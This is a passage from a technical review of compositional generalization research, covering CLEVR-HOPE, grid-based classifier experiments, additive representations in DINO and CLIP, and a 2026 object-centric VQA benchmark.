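Berlot-Attwell and colleagues argue that diversity helps because a model trained on many different pairs of colour and shape learns how the two attributes combine. Training on only a few pairs does little to make it learn a general rule.

A count of the remaining partners makes this more concrete:

- **Large rubber (diversity 4).** Every large object in training is metal, and every rubber object is small. Each value gives away the other.
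- **Rubber cylinder (6).** Every cylinder is metal, but a rubber object can be a cube or a sphere.
- **Rubber cyan (16).** Every cyan object is metal, but rubber objects come in seven colours. Few objects are cyan, so a rule based on this colour rarely helps in training.
- **Cyan cylinder (24).** Neither value gives away the other. Cyan objects have two shapes, and cylinders have seven colours.

SQOOP showed a similar effect, with some networks improving a great deal when each object was paired with a second partner. On this account, the gap is large when the missing pair leaves a shortcut that is reliable and often useful, and the number of combinations matters because it determines how good the shortcuts are.

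### Is it diversity or the kind of attribute?

In the 29 datasets, diversity depends entirely on the attribute types. Colour is always in the high-diversity pairs, and the lowest-diversity pairs are always size and material. Colour may simply be easy for networks to recombine. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledged this problem in the first version of their study.

The kind of attribute seems to matter. Among the pairs with a diversity of 6, LXMERT trained from scratch had an average gap of 11.3 points for material and shape but 7.3 for size and shape. Other datasets also have unusually difficult pairs. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that almost no type of network could handle new combinations of shape and size in every dataset that included them.

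For the final version of the study, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore ran a control that used only colour and shape. They trained LXMERT from scratch on separate training sets with a diversity of 4, 8, 16 or 24. The gap on full scenes was about 7.5 points at a diversity of 4 and nearly disappeared at 16 and 24. The attribute types were the same throughout, so they can't explain this change.

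Even with this control, some of the original difference between the pairs may come from the attributes themselves. A diversity of 4 produced a gap of about 7.5 points for colour and shape but 13.8 for size and material. The control also covers only one pair of attribute types and one model.

### Is it diversity or coverage?

A second quantity changes along with diversity. Coverage is the share of possible combinations that appear in training. Leaving out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations of size and material but only a twenty-fourth of the combinations of colour and shape:

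| Diversity | Combinations in training | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 16 | 15 | 94% |
| 24 | 23 | 96% |

The gap may therefore shrink because training contains more combinations, because it leaves out a smaller share of them, or for both reasons.

The control doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of coverage, because coverage probably rose with diversity there too. The researchers varied the number of colour-shape combinations but do not state how many they withheld at each level. They may have used smaller grids, such as two colours and two shapes for a diversity of 4, and left out one pair each time. Coverage would then rise from 75% to 96%, as in the main experiment. Or they may have kept all eight colours and three shapes and trained on only some of the 24 combinations, in which case coverage would rise even more steeply.

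A comparison with CoGenT suggests that the number of combinations seen in training does not by itself explain the gap. CoGenT's training images contain 16 colour-shape combinations, about as many as the 15 that remain when CLEVR-HOPE leaves out one combination of material and colour. Tensor-NMN's gap was about 23 to 25 points on CoGenT but only 2.4 on the two CLEVR-HOPE attribute pairs of this size. The training images covered 67% of possible combinations in CoGenT and 94% in these CLEVR-HOPE tests. The tests also differ in other ways, including CoGenT's unusually strong colour shortcut and looser control of the questions.

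CoGenT has a diversity of 24 under the researchers' definition, the same as the cyan-cylinder dataset, on which Tensor-NMN had no gap on full scenes. The definition counts possible combinations, so the value is the same whether a training set lacks one pair or eight.

One way to separate the two explanations is to add new attribute values while keeping coverage constant. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) reports that accuracy on the shapes of objects in new combinations rose steadily as the number of colours in training increased from 8 to 216. Training with 216 colours on a quarter of the data gave much better results on new combinations than training with 8 colours on all of it. If training covered a similar share of the combinations in both cases, the number of values must matter independently of coverage.

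### Are the questions about unseen pairs simply harder?

The two full-scene test sets contain different kinds of question. Every question in the unseen-pair test mentions the held-out pair and so describes an object by at least two attributes, while many questions in the comparison set are simpler. But the answer to "Are there any rubber cylinders?" is always "yes" in the unseen-pair test, because every image contains one. These differences in difficulty could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

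The scenes probably differ too. A scene with many objects is more likely to contain a rubber cylinder, so removing every scene that has one leaves a set with fewer objects on average. If the researchers discarded whole scenes in this way, and scenes of three to ten objects were equally common to begin with, the averages would be:

| Held-out pair | Objects per scene, seen pairs | Objects per scene, unseen pair | Difference |
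|---|---|---|---|
| Large rubber | 5.1 | 6.8 | 1.7 |
| Cyan cylinder | 6.3 | 7.2 | 0.9 |

The unseen-pair scenes would be more crowded in both cases, and the difference would be larger at low diversity. This might explain some of the apparent effect of diversity, and also the slightly higher accuracy on seen pairs at low diversity.

The single-object test answers most of this objection. Each image contains one object and every question has the same form, yet the gaps fall in the same order as on full scenes and are about as large or larger. Much of the failure must therefore come from recognition, as it seems to in CoGenT.

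The reported results for the colour-and-shape control come from full scenes, so scene difficulty could have affected them. A single-object version of the control would have ruled out both attribute type and scene difficulty as explanations. The study also does not report another useful check, which would be to train a model on all the combinations, including rubber cylinders, and compare its accuracy on the two full-scene tests. Any difference would measure how much harder one test's questions are in themselves.

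### What the object detector may already know

Even when LXMERT is "trained from scratch", it still uses a pretrained object detector, which may already have learned about colours, shapes and materials. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues list this as a limitation. The concern is reasonable, since features from a pretrained detector also helped on CoGenT.

If the detector separates colour from other attributes better than it separates material from shape, that could help explain why the pairs with colour have such small gaps. The single-object test doesn't address this possibility, because it uses the same detector. The control partly addresses it. The gap still depended on the training combinations when the detector and attribute types stayed the same, so the detector alone can't explain the effect of diversity.

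LXMERT's pretrained detector could make every gap smaller than it would be in a model that learned vision from scratch. The Tensor-NMN results can't show whether it does, because that model also uses a pretrained image network. But the two models use different networks and their gaps came in the same order, so that order is probably not caused by LXMERT's detector.

### Similar effects outside visual question answering

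Berlot-Attwell and colleagues expected their findings to extend to other tasks. Rahimi and colleagues found a similar benefit from varied training questions. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers.

A study of language separates the effects of variety and quantity more clearly. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) trained Transformers to turn English sentences into logical formulas. Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. Adding 60% more training sentences with the same structures but different words left accuracy at about 2%. In a related experiment, adding another kind of noun phrase, such as "a man painting the spaceship", in both positions raised accuracy from zero to 32%, although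 the runs varied widely.

When the new phrases appeared only as subjects, accuracy stayed at 0.2%. The extra variety helped only when the new phrases also appeared as objects, alongside the phrases in the test. Counting distinct items would not distinguish these two cases, but only the second gave the network evidence that the two kinds of phrase are interchangeable.

Results for image generators are mixed. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. With the total number of images fixed, training on more combinations helped more than training on more images of each. When training covered 75% of the colour and shape combinations, the models got both attributes right in every held-out combination. CLEVR-HOPE's size and material pairs have the same 75% coverage but an accuracy gap of about 14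 points. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that coverage alone determines the gap.

*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found a clearer benefit from more data. It compared training sets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 images. For attributes and spatial relations, larger sets raised accuracy on unseen combinations but barely changed accuracy on seen ones, so the gap narrowed. Accuracy on unseen combinations still fell as the researchers withheld more of them, especially for spatial relations.

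## More images or more combinations: classifiers trained on part of a grid

In CLEVR-HOPE, the gap levelled off as the training set grew, and it was smaller for pairs of attribute types with more possible combinations. The questions, the crowded scenes and the pretrained object detector made those results harder to interpret. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Arnas Uselis, Andrea Dittadi and Seong Joon Oh removed all three. Their classifiers receive an image of one object and name two of its attributes, such as a digit and its colour.

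### n values, k partners

Each attribute has n values, so there are n × n combinations. Each value appears in training with k partners from the other attribute, much as each SQOOP object had k partners. Training therefore includes n × k combinations, and the other n × (n − k) form the test. With three digits, three colours and k = 2, the grid could look like this:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
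| Digit 0 | training | training | unseen |
| Digit 3 | unseen | training | training |
| Digit 6 | training | unseen | training |

The partners follow a pattern that shifts by one place in each row and wraps around at the edge. Coverage is k/n, here 67%. The researchers used six datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Attributes | Largest n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | Handwritten digits | Digit, colour | 10 |
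| dSprites | Drawn hearts | Size, orientation | 6 |
| Shapes3D | Drawn 3D objects | Size, colour | 8 |
| FSprites | Irregular drawn outlines | Shape, orientation | 14 |
| PUG | Realistic renderings of animals | Animal, background | 60 |
| MPI3D | Photographs of simple objects | Shape, colour | varies |

Images of the same combination also differ in ways the classifier doesn't have to predict, such as position. Most of the classifiers were ResNet-50s, a standard convolutional network, trained from scratch with a separate linear output layer for each attribute.

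To give the networks every advantage, the researchers measured accuracy on the unseen combinations after each pass through the training data and kept the version that did best. In most studies this would be a serious fault, but here it means the reported losses in accuracy are, if anything, too small.

Each network's two output layers share the rest of the network, which the researchers thought would encourage it to reuse features. This sharing may also have made the networks worse at unseen combinations. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained networks to identify an object and the angle it was viewed from. Two separate networks did much better on unseen combinations than one shared network, although the shared network was slightly better on seen ones.

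### Near 100% on seen combinations, below chance on some unseen ones

With n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy on seen combinations was close to 100% in every dataset. On unseen combinations, accuracy at naming the digit fell to roughly 22%, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three digits.

A network may do worse than guessing because of how the grid pairs colours with digits. Blue occurs in training only with the digits 3 and 6. If a network uses colour to narrow down the digit, it rules out 0, the only digit shown in blue in the test. The same happens with the other two colours. CoGenT's colour swap created a similar problem, and TbD-net also fell below chance there when identifying the shapes of objects in new colours.

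In each dataset, at least one attribute lost little accuracy, with drops ranging from 3 points for orientation in FSprites to 17 points for object colour in Shapes3D. An average over both attributes would hide the difference between the two, much as an average over all three shapes would have hidden the differences between shapes in CoGenT.

A preference for some attributes over others, like the one Scimeca and colleagues measured, could produce this pattern. However, their residual network relied on size first, then shape, then orientation, whereas orientation was the attribute that survived in FSprites. Some pairs of attributes are also hard in themselves, and *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* names size and height in MPI3D as one of them.

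### Four times as many images

To test whether more data would help, the researchers set n = 3 and k = 1 and increased the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images on Colored-MNIST and Shapes3D, and to up to 120,000 on dSprites and FSprites. Even with four times the data, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 points on new combinations.

But at k = 1 each colour appears with only one shape, as in the earlier example of red cubes and blue spheres, so more such images cannot teach a classifier to tell colour from shape. The labels "red" and "cube" apply to exactly the same images, so the colour and shape outputs receive identical training. On a blue cube, both outputs are as likely to follow the colour as the shape, so the classifier will answer either "blue sphere" or "red cube" and get one attribute wrong.

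Averaged over many random starts, the mean accuracy for the two attributes can't exceed 50%, apart from a small boost from choosing the best version on the test set. The design therefore causes a loss of about 50 points. The actual losses were larger, probably because with three values a network can give an answer that fits neither attribute.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, state a more general condition. The training combinations must be connected, meaning that no group of parts may occur only with each other. They prove, for a broad family of artificial tasks, that without this connection several different rules produce identical training data. At k = 1, every pair is disconnected from the others.

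A fair test of whether more images help therefore needs at least k = 2. The researchers ran one on the MPI3D photographs, with n = 3 and k = 2, and more images didn't help there either. They also didn't help in a comparison on FSprites, where a Vision Transformer (a Transformer that processes images) was trained with 13 of 14 possible partners for each value. It scored 66.0% on unseen combinations after training on 60,000 images and 57.3% after training on 120,000.

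### More partners and more values

Adding combinations did help. These are the accuracies on unseen combinations of digit and colour, with 60,000 training images in each case:

| Partners for each value | Coverage | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 95.1% | 94.5% |

Doubling the number of training combinations without adding images reduced ResNet-50's error rate from 34% to about 5%. The researchers write that ResNet-50 consistently did better than the Vision Transformer on unseen combinations, but at 40% coverage ResNet-50 was five percentage points behind.

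In this design, the test changes as k grows, because every combination added to training leaves the test set. Madan and colleagues had avoided this problem in a 2020 experiment with photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six angles. They always tested on the same six of the 36 combinations, chosen so that each vehicle and each angle appeared once. They varied how many of the other 30 appeared in training while keeping the number of images constant.

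As the training set became more varied, accuracy on unseen combinations rose substantially, while accuracy on seen combinations fell somewhat because each vehicle appeared in more views with fewer images of each. As in CLEVR-HOPE, choosing a training set by in-distribution accuracy would have led to worse accuracy on unseen combinations.

Accuracy on unseen combinations also improved in an experiment where Uselis, Dittadi and Oh increased the number of values, n, without changing the number of images. They left out one partner for each value, so that k = n − 1. Coverage therefore increased with n, from 67% at n = 3 to 90% at n = 10, which leaves the same ambiguity as in CLEVR-HOPE.

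Their results for fixed k are more useful. With k = 2, going from four values to ten raises the number of training combinations from 8 to 20 but lowers coverage from 50% to 20%. Accuracy still rose with the number of values in all four datasets for which they report this comparison, so the number of combinations matters even when coverage falls. For attributes such as size and orientation, adding values also puts neighbouring values closer together, so an unseen combination may look more like the seen ones near it. That could explain some of the improvement for those attributes, but not the improvement for digits.

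Redhardt and colleagues' results are compatible with the grid experiments, although the title of their study suggests that scale is enough. They trained plain networks on artificial tasks, each built by combining a few modules from a fixed set, and tested them on new combinations of modules. More data in their experiments meant more distinct combinations, whereas adding images in the grid experiments helped little only when the combinations stayed the same. The number of training tasks needed for good results grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, so the networks didn't need to be trained on most of them. Larger networks also did better, as long as the training tasks were varied enough.

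### Three phases of learning

The researchers then took three measurements of the vectors that the trained networks produce just before the output layers. They used 100 images of each combination, including the unseen ones.

The first measurement was whether an attribute can be read out of the vectors. They trained a new linear classifier on vectors from all combinations and measured its accuracy on other images. The second was how closely the vectors fit a sum of parts, one for each attribute value. They expressed this as R², the share of the variation in the vectors that such sums explain, where 1 is a perfect fit. The third was the cosine between the parts for one attribute and the parts for the other, which is 0 if they are perpendicular.

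As coverage increased, the networks went through three phases:

| Coverage | Can the attributes be read out? | Sum of parts | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Poorly, below 80% | No | About chance |
| 25–75% | Yes, close to 100% | Begins to appear | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Yes | R² above 0.8, cosine below 0.1 | Above 90% on most datasets |

The phase boundaries are approximate. In their own summary, the researchers start the second phase at 10% and allow a cosine of up to 0.2 in the third. The measurements also can't show that the sum structure causes the better accuracy, because both increase with coverage.

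### Readable is not the same as additive

In the middle phase, the vectors contain enough information to identify both attributes, yet the networks still get 20–40% of the unseen combinations wrong. A small example shows how this can happen.

Suppose a network turns each image into two numbers. Red contributes (5, 0), blue (1, 0), cube (0, 1) and sphere (0, 5), and the vector for an object is the sum of its parts:

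| Object | Vector | In training? |
|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | (1, 1) | yes |
| Red cube | (5, 1) | yes |
| Blue sphere | (1, 5) | yes |
| Red sphere | (5, 5) | no |

The three training combinations determine the fourth:

**red sphere = red cube − blue cube + blue sphere**

**(5, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 5) = (5, 5)**

Subtracting a blue cube from a red cube leaves only the difference between red and blue, and adding that difference to a blue sphere gives a red sphere. The FiLM paper uses the same arithmetic on its network's settings.

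A classifier trained without any red spheres can now recognise one. If it places each boundary as far as possible from the training examples, it labels an object red when the first number is above 3 and a sphere when the second is above 3. The red sphere at (5, 5) meets both conditions.

Now suppose the network puts the red sphere at (2, 9) instead and leaves the other three objects where they were. The classifier learns the same rules, since its training data haven't changed, and labels the red sphere blue because 2 is less than 3. The two numbers are still enough to determine colour, because four times the first plus the second gives 21 and 17 for the red objects and 5 and 9 for the blue ones. A classifier trained on all four combinations could learn this rule, but the first three alone give no reason to prefer it.

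A probe trained on every combination can therefore show only that the information is present, not that a classifier trained on some combinations will find it in the others.

### Why two partners can be enough

The researchers prove that if the vectors are exact sums, then under certain assumptions, two training combinations for each value are enough to learn a linear classifier that classifies every unseen combination correctly. With 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, that would mean training on 120 of the 3,600 combinations.

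The proof links combinations through shared values. In the grid of digits and colours above, the blue 0 is unseen, but it equals the green 0 minus the green 3 plus the blue 3, all of which occur in training. In larger grids, some combinations need a longer chain of such steps. At k = 1 no chain exists, because no two digits share a colour.

The published proof contains a small error that doesn't affect the result. It treats the 2n training combinations as 2n independent equations for 2n unknown parts, but one equation is redundant because adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every digit leaves all the sums unchanged. The classifier needs only the sums, so the parts don't have to be uniquely determined, and 2n − 1 well-chosen combinations would be enough.

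The choice of combinations does matter. Suppose 0 and 3 appear only in red and green, while 6 and 9 appear only in blue and yellow. Each value has two partners, but no chain of training combinations connects red to 6, so the training data don't determine the vector for a red 6. The wrap-around pattern used in the experiments avoids such disconnected groups.

The result also depends on assumptions that may fail in practice:

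- The vectors must be exact sums, and the proof takes this as given. It doesn't show that a network trained on two combinations for each value will produce such vectors. The digit classifiers with n = 3 and k = 2 evidently didn't, and the trained networks came close only at high coverage.
- The parts must be independent enough to span 2n − 1 dimensions. Different sizes may instead lie along a single line or curve, and with enough values there may not be enough dimensions. The researchers expect that a weaker assumption would do.

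Even with well-separated attributes, later layers can spoil the result. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analyse kernel models, which keep their representation fixed and train only the final weights. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. For an object with two attributes, the model's output is then a sum of three terms:

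**output = colour term + shape term + term for this particular pair**

The third term lets the model memorise training pairs, but it is absent for pairs that never occurred in training. Suppose the correct output for a red cube is 10, and training assigns 3 of that to the pair. The separate terms then contribute only 7, so the output for an unseen combination that relies on them can be too low. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. A second problem, shortcut bias, occurs when uneven training data link one attribute to the answer for another. Their theory also captured the behaviour of convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers on tasks with a similar structure.

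A purely linear classifier has no pair term, so it can't have this kind of memorization leak. But it also can't learn some simple tasks, such as judging whether two items belong to the same group. Naming a colour is easier than answering many VQA questions.

### Frozen features from DINO and CLIP

The two-partner result is most promising for networks that have already learned good vectors from other data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh tested several of these networks, including versions of DINO, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. They used each network's vectors without training it further.

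The first test used two combinations for each value to calculate the parts, as in the proof, and then used those parts to classify the unseen combinations. On every dataset, the best model scored above 90% for at least one attribute. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on attributes such as shape, size and orientation. No model was perfect, which suggests that the vectors are only partly additive.

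In the second test, they trained small classifiers on the frozen vectors for the seen combinations. These are the accuracies on FSprites, first with a linear classifier and then with a small nonlinear network:

| Frozen model | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs | 59% / 55% | 67% / 65% | 75% / 75% | 79% / 82% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 60% / 67% | 71% / 80% | 76% / 88% | 80% / 92% |
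| DINO, large Vision Transformer | 68% / 70% | 78% / 83% | 84% / 91% | 86% / 95% |
| CLIP, large Vision Transformer | 61% / 64% | 70% / 74% | 75% / 79% | 76% / 84% |

Pretraining helped, but every model still needed training on varied combinations. With a nonlinear classifier, the large DINO model's accuracy rose from 70% at 25% coverage to 95% at 93% coverage. The ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 80.1% at the highest coverage, better than a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors. For DINO, nonlinear classifiers did considerably better than linear ones at high coverage, so linear classifiers can't use some of the useful information in its vectors.

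Even a large pretraining set may not include the combinations a model needs. A collection of 400 million captioned images, for example, lacks many adjective-noun pairs.

### When additive vectors are necessary

The two-partner proof shows that additive vectors are sufficient. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked whether a model could manage without them. They start from three conditions that an ideal model should meet:

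1. Divisibility: for every combination, there is some vector that the classifier would assign to it.
2. Transferability: a classifier trained on any permitted set of combinations is right about all of them.
3. Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities.

They prove that a model can meet all three only if its vectors are sums of parts and the differences within one attribute are perpendicular to the differences within another. The proof covers two-valued attributes and linear classifiers trained by the usual method. For m attributes, the training set can be either any 2^(m−1) + 1 combinations, or one combination plus the m others that differ from it in one attribute. With two attributes, both rules require three of the four combinations.

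The vectors in the earlier example meet the requirement. Changing blue to red adds (4, 0) and changing cube to sphere adds (0, 4). These directions are perpendicular, so any three of the four objects produce the same boundaries.

A slanted version shows what can go wrong without the right angle. Keep the blue cube at (1, 1) and the red cube at (5, 1), but put the blue sphere at (4, 5) and the red sphere at (8, 5). These vectors are still sums of parts. A classifier that uses the widest possible margin learns different colour rules depending on which object is missing:

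| Missing from training | Rule for "red" | Result on the missing object |
|---|---|---|
| Red sphere | 4 × first number − 3 × second number is above 9 | 17, correctly called red |
| Blue sphere | First number is above 3 | 4, wrongly called red |

The proof relies on the same fact about margins. Standard training pushes a linear classifier towards the widest margin. The colour boundary can stay the same for every permitted training set only if changing an object's shape moves the object parallel to that boundary.

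Uselis and colleagues also show that the vectors need at least as many dimensions as there are attributes, however many values each attribute has. The number of combinations can therefore grow very large without requiring equally large vectors.

Pretrained models from DINO, CLIP and a similar family called SigLIP partly matched this ideal. Sums of parts explained a moderate share of the variation, with R² between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The average cosine between the parts of different attributes was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights.

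Models whose vectors were more additive also did better on new combinations. Uselis and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and testing them on others. The relationship held on all three main datasets and for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%. It is a correlation between models, and better pretraining could improve both measures without one causing the other.

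The theorem is about perfect generalization, so it can't be used to predict how many errors a model with an R² of 0.5 will make. It also assumes that a model's vector for an image depends only on the image. VQA models such as FiLM change the image features depending on the question, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

### The same comparison in image generators

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* reports a similar comparison for models that draw coloured shapes on request, varying how many colours each shape appeared in during training. Every training set had about 15,000 images. When each shape had appeared in two colours on average, the models got both shape and colour right in about 40% of unseen combinations. Accuracy was between 59% and 100% with four colours per shape, and 100% with six or more.

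Some of these comparisons also keep coverage constant. At 25% coverage, average accuracy was 38% with 8 training combinations and 100% with 32, although accuracy with 8 varied widely between runs and the result for 32 comes from a single run. More combinations didn't help with every pair of attributes. When the models had to draw a given number of a given shape, they got the shape right only 10% of the time even at 75% coverage, mostly because they drew objects that touched and merged.

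## Richer scenes with fewer training combinations: a 2026 benchmark

In the grid experiments, classifiers had to name two attributes of the single object in each image. Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues returned to questions about full scenes in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026). They built training sets of equal size with many, fewer or very few kinds of object, and tested every model on kinds that appeared in none of the training sets.

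### Three synthetic worlds

CLEVRTex replaces CLEVR's plain colours with materials such as denim, gravel and rusty metal, and adds shapes such as teapots and monkey heads. Super-CLEVR consists of vehicles, and MOVi-C of everyday objects such as sandals and blenders. An object type is one complete combination of properties, such as a small denim teapot. Kapl and colleagues reserved a fifth of the types in each world for testing and drew the training types from the rest:

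| World | Properties | All types | Training types: easy, medium, hard | Test types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 8 shapes, 3 sizes, 8 materials | 192 | about 154, 77, 38 | about 38 |
| Super-CLEVR | 21 shapes, 2 sizes, 2 materials, 8 colours, 4 textures | 2,688 | about 269, 134, 27 | about 538 |
| MOVi-C | 36 shapes, 3 sizes | 108 | about 86, 43, 22 | about 22 |

Each scene contains three to six objects. Each of the nine training sets has 40,000 images, with another 4,000 for validation and 4,000 for the in-distribution test. Another 4,000 images in each world form the unseen-combination test. With about 42 questions per image, a model trains on roughly 1.7 million questions and answers about 170,000 in each test.

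Every object in the unseen-combination scenes is of a reserved type, whereas a CLEVR-HOPE test scene needed only one unfamiliar object. A question about three objects may therefore require a model to recognise three new combinations, so the accuracy gaps should be larger than in CLEVR-HOPE.

In CLEVRTex and MOVi-C, the easy, medium and hard training sets contain 80%, 40% and 20% of all types. Kapl and colleagues first tried the same shares for Super-CLEVR, but models handled unseen types as well as familiar ones, so they cut the shares to 10%, 5% and 1%. They attribute the need for smaller shares to Super-CLEVR objects having many properties, not all of which matter equally for answering questions.

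A count of pairs supports this explanation. Each pairing of a shape with a colour in Super-CLEVR covers 16 object types, which differ in size, material and texture. If the researchers drew types at random, only about 3% of test objects would have had a new pairing of shape and colour even with 20% of types in training. The other 97% would have been new only in some longer list of properties, which few questions depend on. The same calculation for the final training sets gives:

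| Share of test objects with | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| a new pair of shape and material (CLEVRTex) | 4% | 35% | 64% |
| a new pair of shape and colour (Super-CLEVR) | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| an entirely new shape (MOVi-C) | 4% | 36% | 63% |

The test objects stay the same, but they become less familiar as the training set includes fewer object types. Most test objects in easy CLEVRTex are new only as a combination of three properties, while most in hard CLEVRTex also contain a pair of properties that never appear together in training.

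The problem is more serious in MOVi-C, whose hard training set has about 22 object types, so at least 14 of the 36 shapes never appear in it. Kapl and colleagues write that the models saw every property of the test objects during training. For hard MOVi-C, that can be true only if they chose the object types so that none of the missing shapes appears in the test. Otherwise, part of the test uses shapes the models never saw in training, and low scores on that part don't measure systematicity.

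### Seen accuracy rises while unseen accuracy falls

One of the main image encoders is DINOv2, a later version of the DINO networks from the grid experiments. It divides the image into 256 patches and produces a vector for each. A small Transformer takes these vectors and the question and selects an answer from a fixed list, which has 28 options for CLEVRTex. This set-up follows *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues, 2024). Kapl and colleagues used two versions of this Transformer, one with two layers and one with five.

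With the larger answering model, DINOv2 had these results on CLEVRTex, shown beside those of a question-only baseline:

| Training set | DINOv2, seen | DINOv2, unseen | Gap in points | Question only, seen | Question only, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (80% of types) | 90.9% | 85.4% | 5.5 | 46.0% | 42.0% |
| Medium (40%) | 93.4% | 70.3% | 23.1 | 48.3% | 41.8% |
| Hard (20%) | 92.9% | 55.4% | 37.5 | 52.8% | 41.4% |

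From the easy set to the hard set, the larger answering model's accuracy on unseen combinations fell by 30 points, while its in-distribution accuracy rose by two. Its in-distribution accuracy was slightly higher on the medium set than on the hard one. The rise was clearer with the smaller model, which went from 73.9% to 76.6% to 82.6% on seen combinations and from 69.5% to 58.8% to 50.0% on unseen ones. The larger model showed the same pattern in the other two worlds. Between the easy and hard sets of Super-CLEVR, its in-distribution accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.2% while its accuracy on unseen combinations fell from 68.1% to 51.7%. On MOVi-C, the first rose from 78.8% to 84.0% and the second fell from 60.0% to 54.0%.

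The ordinary test gets easier when the training set has fewer object types, because the test uses those same types. The model then has fewer types to tell apart and more examples of each. If scenes with three, four, five and six objects are equally common, the 40,000 training images contain about 180,000 objects. That is about 1,200 examples of each type in the easy CLEVRTex set and about 4,700 in the hard one.

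The answers also become easier to guess. In the easy set, a teapot can have almost any of the eight materials. In the hard set, a random draw leaves each shape with only about four materials, so the word "teapot" rules out about half the answers to a question about material. As a result, the question-only baseline rose by almost seven points on seen combinations but did not improve on unseen ones. A model that sees the image can use the same shortcut when it recognises a teapot but can't clearly identify its material.

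On seen combinations, DINOv2 beat the question-only baseline by about 45 points after training on the easy or medium set and by 40 after training on the hard set. Its higher in-distribution scores therefore don't show that it used the images better. On unseen combinations, its lead shrank from 43 points to 14.

A larger answering model did not solve the problem. With 10 layers, accuracy on the unseen CLEVRTex types was 84.9%, 70.0% and 55.2% after training on the easy, medium and hard sets, almost the same as with five. With 15 layers, it was one to two points lower. When Kapl and colleagues gave the MOVi-C test scenes backgrounds that never occurred in training, DINOv2's scores changed by less than half a point, so the losses on MOVi-C came from the objects.

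### How the two accuracies can still be correlated

Kapl and colleagues also report that in-distribution and unseen-combination accuracy are strongly correlated, with coefficients above 0.9. They calculated the correlation separately for each training set, so it covers only models trained on the same combinations and leaves out comparisons between models trained on many combinations and models trained on few, where the two accuracies diverge.

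The comparison covers 12 image representations, each tested with both sizes of answering model, at the end of training. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the results follow a straight line, ranged from 0.91 on hard CLEVRTex to 0.99 on easy CLEVRTex and easy Super-CLEVR. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, ranged from 0.90 to 0.99.

The plots also show two reference models, the question-only baseline and a model that receives the true object properties. The correlation coefficients appear to exclude both, since such extreme cases can distort a correlation. For hard CLEVRTex, the Pearson correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.91 across the 24 ordinary models and 0.85 with the reference models included.

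In-distribution accuracy can be much higher than accuracy on unseen combinations even when the two are strongly correlated. On hard CLEVRTex, the 24 models scored between 68.6% and 94.8% in distribution, but only between 46.4% and 59.3% on unseen combinations.

### Perfect perception is not always enough

The model with the true object properties shows how much of the loss comes from perception. It uses the same kind of answering model but receives a correct description of every visible object in place of DINOv2's vectors. With five layers, its results were:

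| World | Training set | Seen | Unseen | Gap in points | DINOv2's gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | Easy | 99.7% | 99.2% | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| CLEVRTex | Medium | 99.7% | 97.5% | 2.2 | 23.1 |
| CLEVRTex | Hard | 99.6% | 76.2% | 23.4 | 37.5 |
| Super-CLEVR | Easy | 95.8% | 93.3% | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| Super-CLEVR | Medium | 97.0% | 91.6% | 5.4 | 16.0 |
| Super-CLEVR | Hard | 97.1% | 67.0% | 30.1 | 33.5 |
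| MOVi-C | Easy | 99.0% | 96.3% | 2.7 | 18.8 |
| MOVi-C | Medium | 98.9% | 84.2% | 14.7 | 26.2 |
| MOVi-C | Hard | 98.7% | 78.8% | 19.9 | 30.0 |

Its in-distribution accuracy was close to 100% on CLEVRTex and MOVi-C and 96–97% on Super-CLEVR, but it scored below 80% on unseen combinations after training on any of the hard sets.

When training included many object types, giving the model each object's true properties removed most of the gap. On medium CLEVRTex, for example, the model using DINOv2 lost 23 points, while the model given true properties lost only two. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to recognise the new objects or to extract their properties from DINOv2's vectors. When training included few types, most of the gap remained even with true properties, and on hard Super-CLEVR it was 30 points.

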